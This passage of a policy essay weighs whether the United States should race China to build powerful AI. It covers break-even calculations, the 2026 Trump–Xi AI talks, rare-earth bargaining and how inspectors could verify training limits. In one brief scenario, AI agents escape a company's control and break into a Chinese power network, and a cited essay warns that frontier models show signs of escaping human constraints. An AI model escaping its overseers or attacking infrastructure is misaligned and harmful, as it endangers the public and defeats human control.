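Racing scored 0.754 on average and dropping out scored 0.722, the opposite of what niplav had expected. Campaigning for an international project instead of racing scored 0.748 if the campaign had a 10% chance of success and 0.774 if it had a 20% chance. niplav tried only those two figures and concluded that campaigning was better if its chance of success was at least 20%, but by the model's numbers, campaigning overtakes racing at about 12%.

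A commenter found a more important problem. niplav drew the American and Chinese arrival dates separately, each from a range of several decades, so the United States won only about 53% of the simulated races even though China's date was on average one year later. But if one country finds powerful AI easy to build, the other probably will too. The commenter suggested placing China a year behind the United States in every run, give or take a year. The United States would then win 84% of the time, racing would score 0.82, and a campaign for an international project would need about a 38% chance of success to beat that score.

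Other objections count against racing. One reader accused niplav of assuming the conclusion, and the model's results partly support this. The overall chance of extinction in the model is about 15% whether the United States races or drops out, because niplav assumed that the difficulty of controlling AI depends little on human effort, so extra time adds little safety.

niplav's personal estimates were much gloomier than the ones in the model, which were meant to represent a typical reader. In a comment, niplav put the chance of doom at about 60%, mostly from races, and at 45% without a race. With those figures and the model's own values, racing would score 0.38 even if the United States were certain to win, and dropping out would score 0.47. The author of the best-known calculation in favour of racing therefore held beliefs that, put into the same calculation, count against it.

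The simulation also leaves out China's reaction. If both governments prefer to go slowly, an American decision to race could start the race it is meant to win. niplav regretted not knowing how to model this. Several readers added that hardly anyone wants the United States to stop while China continues. They want it to offer a joint slowdown and to keep its programme going if China refuses.

### A break-even calculation

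A simpler calculation, using invented numbers, shows which guesses matter most. Let a good future under American leadership be worth 1, a good future under Chinese leadership be worth *v*, and a catastrophe be worth 0. Suppose that racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose also that, if there is no catastrophe, racing raises the chance that the United States leads from 0.6 to 0.9.

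Out of 100 possible futures, we would then expect:

| | American lead | Chinese lead | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without racing | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| With racing | 72 | 8 | 20 |

Racing replaces 28 Chinese-led futures with 18 American-led ones and ten catastrophes. It is worthwhile only if 18 > 28*v*, which means *v* is below about 0.64. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be half as good as an American-led one should therefore race, but not someone who thinks it would be three quarters as good. In a race, niplav values a Chinese-led future at 0.80 and an American-led one at 0.95. The ratio is 0.84, so with these probabilities niplav should not race either.

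The threshold moves a great deal when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Racing pays if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Racing raises it to 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Racing raises it to 0.4 | 0 |
| The chance of catastrophe without racing is 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Racing raises the chance of an American lead only to 0.75 | 0.38 |
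| The chance of an American lead without racing is 0.4 | 0.78 |
| That chance is 0.7 | 0.47 |
| That chance is 0.8 | 0 |

The last row deserves the most attention. If the United States would probably lead anyway, racing can be worthwhile only if a Chinese-led future would be worse than catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's advantage in compute at about tenfold, which makes a 0.8 chance of leading without racing at least as believable as 0.6. The higher figure would be less believable if "not racing" meant a long pause that China did not join.

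Some models of AI races set *v* to zero by treating defeat by a rival state as being as bad as a catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this assumption but acknowledges that it is probably unrealistic, because a state would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. A few people fear permanent tyranny more than extinction. For them, *v* is negative, and racing looks good even in some of the rows with a threshold of 0.

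*v* should also depend on how likely a decisive advantage is. Suppose a temporary Chinese lead would be worth 0.95 and permanent Chinese domination 0.3. Their weighted average falls below 0.64 only if the leader has more than about a 47% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Someone who agrees with *Against racing to AGI* that such an advantage is unlikely could therefore think very badly of the Party and still oppose a race. Someone who expects AI to improve itself within weeks might put the chance above 47%, but should also expect a higher chance of catastrophe, because nobody would have time to correct the AI.

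American backsliding matters in a similar way. If *v* is 0.5, racing is worthwhile as long as the chance that an American winner would turn into a dictatorship no better than a Chinese one is below about 44%. Above that, winning is worth too little to justify racing.

Differences in safety can restore the case for racing. Suppose a Chinese-led future would be worth 0.7, but Chinese developers would carry an extra one-in-five risk of losing control of their AI. The effective value is then 0.56, which is low enough to favor racing again. Shih's argument that the Party would guard its power carefully is a reason to lower the estimate of that extra risk.

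*Counter considerations on AI arms races* warns against comparing the United States with China at the end of the race. A race can leave the United States stronger than China but worse off than if there had been no race. The break-even calculation avoids that mistake, but it treats China's behaviour as fixed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let both countries choose whether to pause or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, both countries race if they fear catastrophe too little and pause if they fear it enough. They are most tempted to race when they are almost level. Roussel and colleagues add a case in which the leader wants to pause, but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

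In that model, a wide American lead makes it easier for the United States to pause, which supports Anthropic's argument. But China's own fear of catastrophe is what keeps it from racing, and export controls do not increase that fear.

### Leaving neither country in charge

Many people outside both countries think neither should lead alone. One of Tomás B.'s readers wanted an elected world parliament. Rendall and colleagues describe more modest proposals, such as an international agency to regulate the most powerful AI, or a single international project to build it, modelled on American plans from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The 1946 plans failed, and the same obstacles remain. Each country would have to let foreigners inspect its most sensitive facilities, and better methods might eventually let someone build dangerous AI with ordinary hardware. Rendall and colleagues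 think joint research on safety could succeed even if everything else failed, because it would help whichever country built advanced AI first.

An international project strong enough to stop all others would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It could be as permanent as an American or Chinese one, and outsiders might have no more say in it if Washington and Beijing divided the power between them. Its main advantage is that the two governments distrust each other, so each would have a reason to watch for abuses by the other. A rule requiring several states to agree before the project does anything drastic might give smaller countries more protection.

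The alternative is for several countries to have roughly equal AI, with no single authority. Malaysia or Brazil could then still play one supplier off against another, as they can today. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when competitors are nearly equal.

The break-even numbers give a rough idea of how likely an agreement must be to justify trying for one. Suppose a joint project would have a 5% chance of catastrophe and otherwise be worth 1. If *v* is 0.5, racing is worth 0.76 and not racing is worth 0.72. Holding back in the hope of an agreement then beats racing if the chance of getting one is above about 17%. If the United States could negotiate first and still race effectively after a refusal, a much smaller chance would be enough, because it would lose only the time spent talking if the attempt failed.

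## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither government has published any limit on what the two countries may build.

### What each government put in writing

| Meeting | In both governments' texts | From one government only |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | Nothing on AI | China: the governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
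| Washington, September 23–25 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | US: both sides will call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | No commitment on AI | US, in interviews: "minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions |

China's foreign ministry announced the AI dialogue four days after the May summit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but not AI. But US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The two governments had not talked directly about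 AI safety for two years.

In September each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are almost identical. Both governments promise another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American version also uses "SI" instead of "AI". The White House says both sides agreed to use Trump's term, but Chinese officials still say "AI".

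The leaders themselves were further apart. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not let strong regulations control the technology. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), mentions no guardrails. In it, Xi asks for closer coordination against AI safety risks, and Trump names super intelligence as a field for cooperation, along with farming and energy.

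Bessent is the only source for the understanding on military AI. He told CNBC on November 20 that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave it free to do so in minor ones. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. An officer who approved 1,000 AI-proposed targets in a day would count as "involved" in every strike, even with less than a minute and a half to review each target.

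In November 2024, Xi had made a narrower but firmer agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded that agreement in their written accounts.

### Whether the dialogue has met

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States shortly before the September summit. That explains why both September texts refer to the "next" exchange.

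It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On November 10 Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview after it mentions a session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange.

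The negotiators have changed since the last official talks, in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led those talks for the United States, and the foreign ministry's North America department led them for China. In 2026, trade negotiators have discussed AI alongside tariffs. They meet often and have their leaders' attention, which the 2024 teams may not have had. But they also have a reason to treat a safety measure as something to exchange for soybean purchases.

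The incident channel could be useful even without any limits on AI. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape its control and break into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A text from CISS, a security research centre at Beijing's Tsinghua University, warns of this kind of misreading. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it.

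Neither side has yet said what counts as an incident, who answers the call or what happens next. Experts from both countries have done some of the groundwork unofficially. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, they worked on a scheme for ranking AI risks and a common understanding of "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

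A channel also fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What China says it wants

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It calls for human control of AI, more say for developing countries, and talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. It also opposes forming exclusive blocs to hold back other countries' AI, and using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. That passage is aimed at American export controls, though it doesn't name the United States.

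Beijing has maintained this position. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

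China has an interest in this. Many UN members use cheap Chinese models and resent American rules on chips, so Beijing can expect more support at the UN than in two-way talks with the United States, which has far more compute. The proposals would also give countries such as Kenya and Indonesia a say, which a deal between Washington and Beijing would not.

In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

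The essay is decent evidence that some people near the leadership take loss of control seriously, although it doesn't commit the government to anything. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, whom Beijing is also telling to adopt AI as fast as they can, and frightening them works against that goal. A sceptic could still read the essay as diplomacy, since alarm about AI supports China's case for global rules that would bind the leading country most.

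### Superintelligence or wider use

American advocates of a race to build AGI often assume that China is racing too. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China did. Critics replied that the commission had shown little evidence of a competing Chinese programme.

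There is some evidence for such an ambition. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English versions often translate this as "artificial general intelligence", though it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. DeepSeek's founder says AGI is his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence.

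Chinese government plans put much more weight on wide use of AI than on reaching AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI. Kyle Chan told Congress much the same about Chinese priorities. Beijing's decision to ration imports of Nvidia's H200 while Chinese developers were short of compute also fits a focus on wide use better, because a government racing to superintelligence would have taken every chip it could get.

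The evidence suggests that the Chinese leadership's main aim for now is the wide use of AI. But Chinese companies are trying to build the most capable systems they can, with state funding and encouragement. The leadership could also change its aim quickly. If American models visibly began to improve themselves, Chinese leaders would have the same reasons to race that Americans have today. A secret programme to do so would not appear in a State Council plan.

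A country that mainly wants AI in its factories would lose little by agreeing to cap the largest training runs. But it would also see less need for a cap, and might not think a distant danger justifies letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### Rare earths

China's best bargaining tool is its control over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. Several are fairly common in the ground, but separating them is difficult and polluting, and China does about 90% of the world's refining. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with Trump, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. Some Western car plants soon stopped work for lack of magnets.

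On October 9, 2025, China added five more elements to its controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad, much as the United States does with chips. A foreign factory would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other listed products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual American threshold for goods going to China is 25%. A second rule covered listed products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the metal came from elsewhere.

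China would, in principle, have refused licences for military users. It would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for AI research with possible military uses or for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, a category that includes every current AI chip. Officials in Beijing could therefore have delayed shipments to suppliers of TSMC and ASML without announcing a ban.

Ten days earlier, Washington had extended its Entity List to firms at least half owned by companies already on it. Trump answered the Chinese rules by threatening an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi then met in South Korea on October 30, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year.

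The two governments describe that truce differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China suspended the October rules but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. In May 2026 the White House was still asking China to deal with shortages of yttrium and scandium, both on the April list.

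In September 2026 the two sides extended the truce, which Chinese texts call the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur consultations (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). It expires in January 2027, and the American suspension of the ownership rule ends on January 10. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce. AsiaOne expects them to decide its future at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

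### Do export controls help or hinder a deal?

Recent events give some support to Salib's argument that Washington can trade controls for concessions. In July 2025 Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software, imposed only weeks earlier, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. That November it suspended the ownership rule for a year in exchange for China suspending the October rules. The National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) reports that participants in unofficial talks in October 2025 also treated the Entity List and rare earths as matters for the same negotiation.

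But in both trades Washington gave up a new restriction and got back roughly the supply of rare earths it had before. It has not yet obtained anything on AI safety this way. Allowing sales of the H200 was its largest concession on chips, and China made no public promise about AI in return. Beijing then let few of the chips in, and Bessent now complains of "a paucity of orders". A control is useful in a negotiation only if the other side wants it lifted. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese negotiators had asked the US to ease controls on high-bandwidth memory. Washington could probably get more for doing that, but it would be giving up one of the limits that constrain Huawei most.

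The opposite claim, that controls make agreement harder, also has mixed support. Controls have not prevented the two governments from talking. Washington announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing protested, but Xi still met Trump, and the Chinese account calls the talks positive and constructive. The May summit also went ahead despite American sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of AI, both described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

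They can still trigger escalation, as they did in October 2025. China has also broken off safety talks over other disputes. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement that depended on regular inspections would be easy to suspend in the same way.

Neither claim explains why the 2026 talks achieved so little. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and Xi, despite the talk of human control, has not publicly offered a specific limit on Chinese developers. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but won't take aggressive action together because they value AI too highly as a means of competing. Until one of them proposes a specific limit, nobody can tell whether lifting the chip controls would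 help to get it accepted.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement could limit the size of training runs, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, would take 100,000 chips about five weeks. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would draw 140 megawatts, as much as a sizeable town, and satellites can detect a building that gives off that much heat. But a cheat could spread the same run over a year, using about 9,500 chips and 13 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

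Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The developer would keep a full record of its training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and read their fingerprints. They would then repeat small parts of the training to check that the record produces those weights, without having to take the model away.

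Random checks work well against large violations. If a forbidden run uses 20,000 of a country's million declared chips, each chip inspectors pick has a 2% chance of being one of them. If they check 150 chips, their chance of missing the run is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%.

This only covers chips that the country has declared. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could compare a declaration with production records. But China probably has hundreds of thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, and it would have to admit to having them. Export controls have made this problem worse by pushing part of China's compute to where inspectors can't easily see it. The cap would also need regular revision, since better methods let developers do more with fewer operations.

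Other promises are harder to verify.

| Promise | What inspectors could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Repeat the tests, and compare fingerprints to confirm that the released model is the tested one | Keep a stronger model secret and use it internally |
| Report serious incidents | Compare reports with attacks or failures that others have noticed | Say nothing about an incident that left no trace outside |
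| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Very little | Remove the approval step with a software update |

The promise about military decisions is the only one of the three that Bessent says the leaders have made in full. It would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and no army would let its rival read the code. Each side would have to rely on spies, defectors and the speed of the other's attacks, which it could observe only after a war had begun.

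Testing is a better place to start. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and CAISI already tests them without anyone's permission. China could test American models in the same way only if Washington or the companies gave it access.
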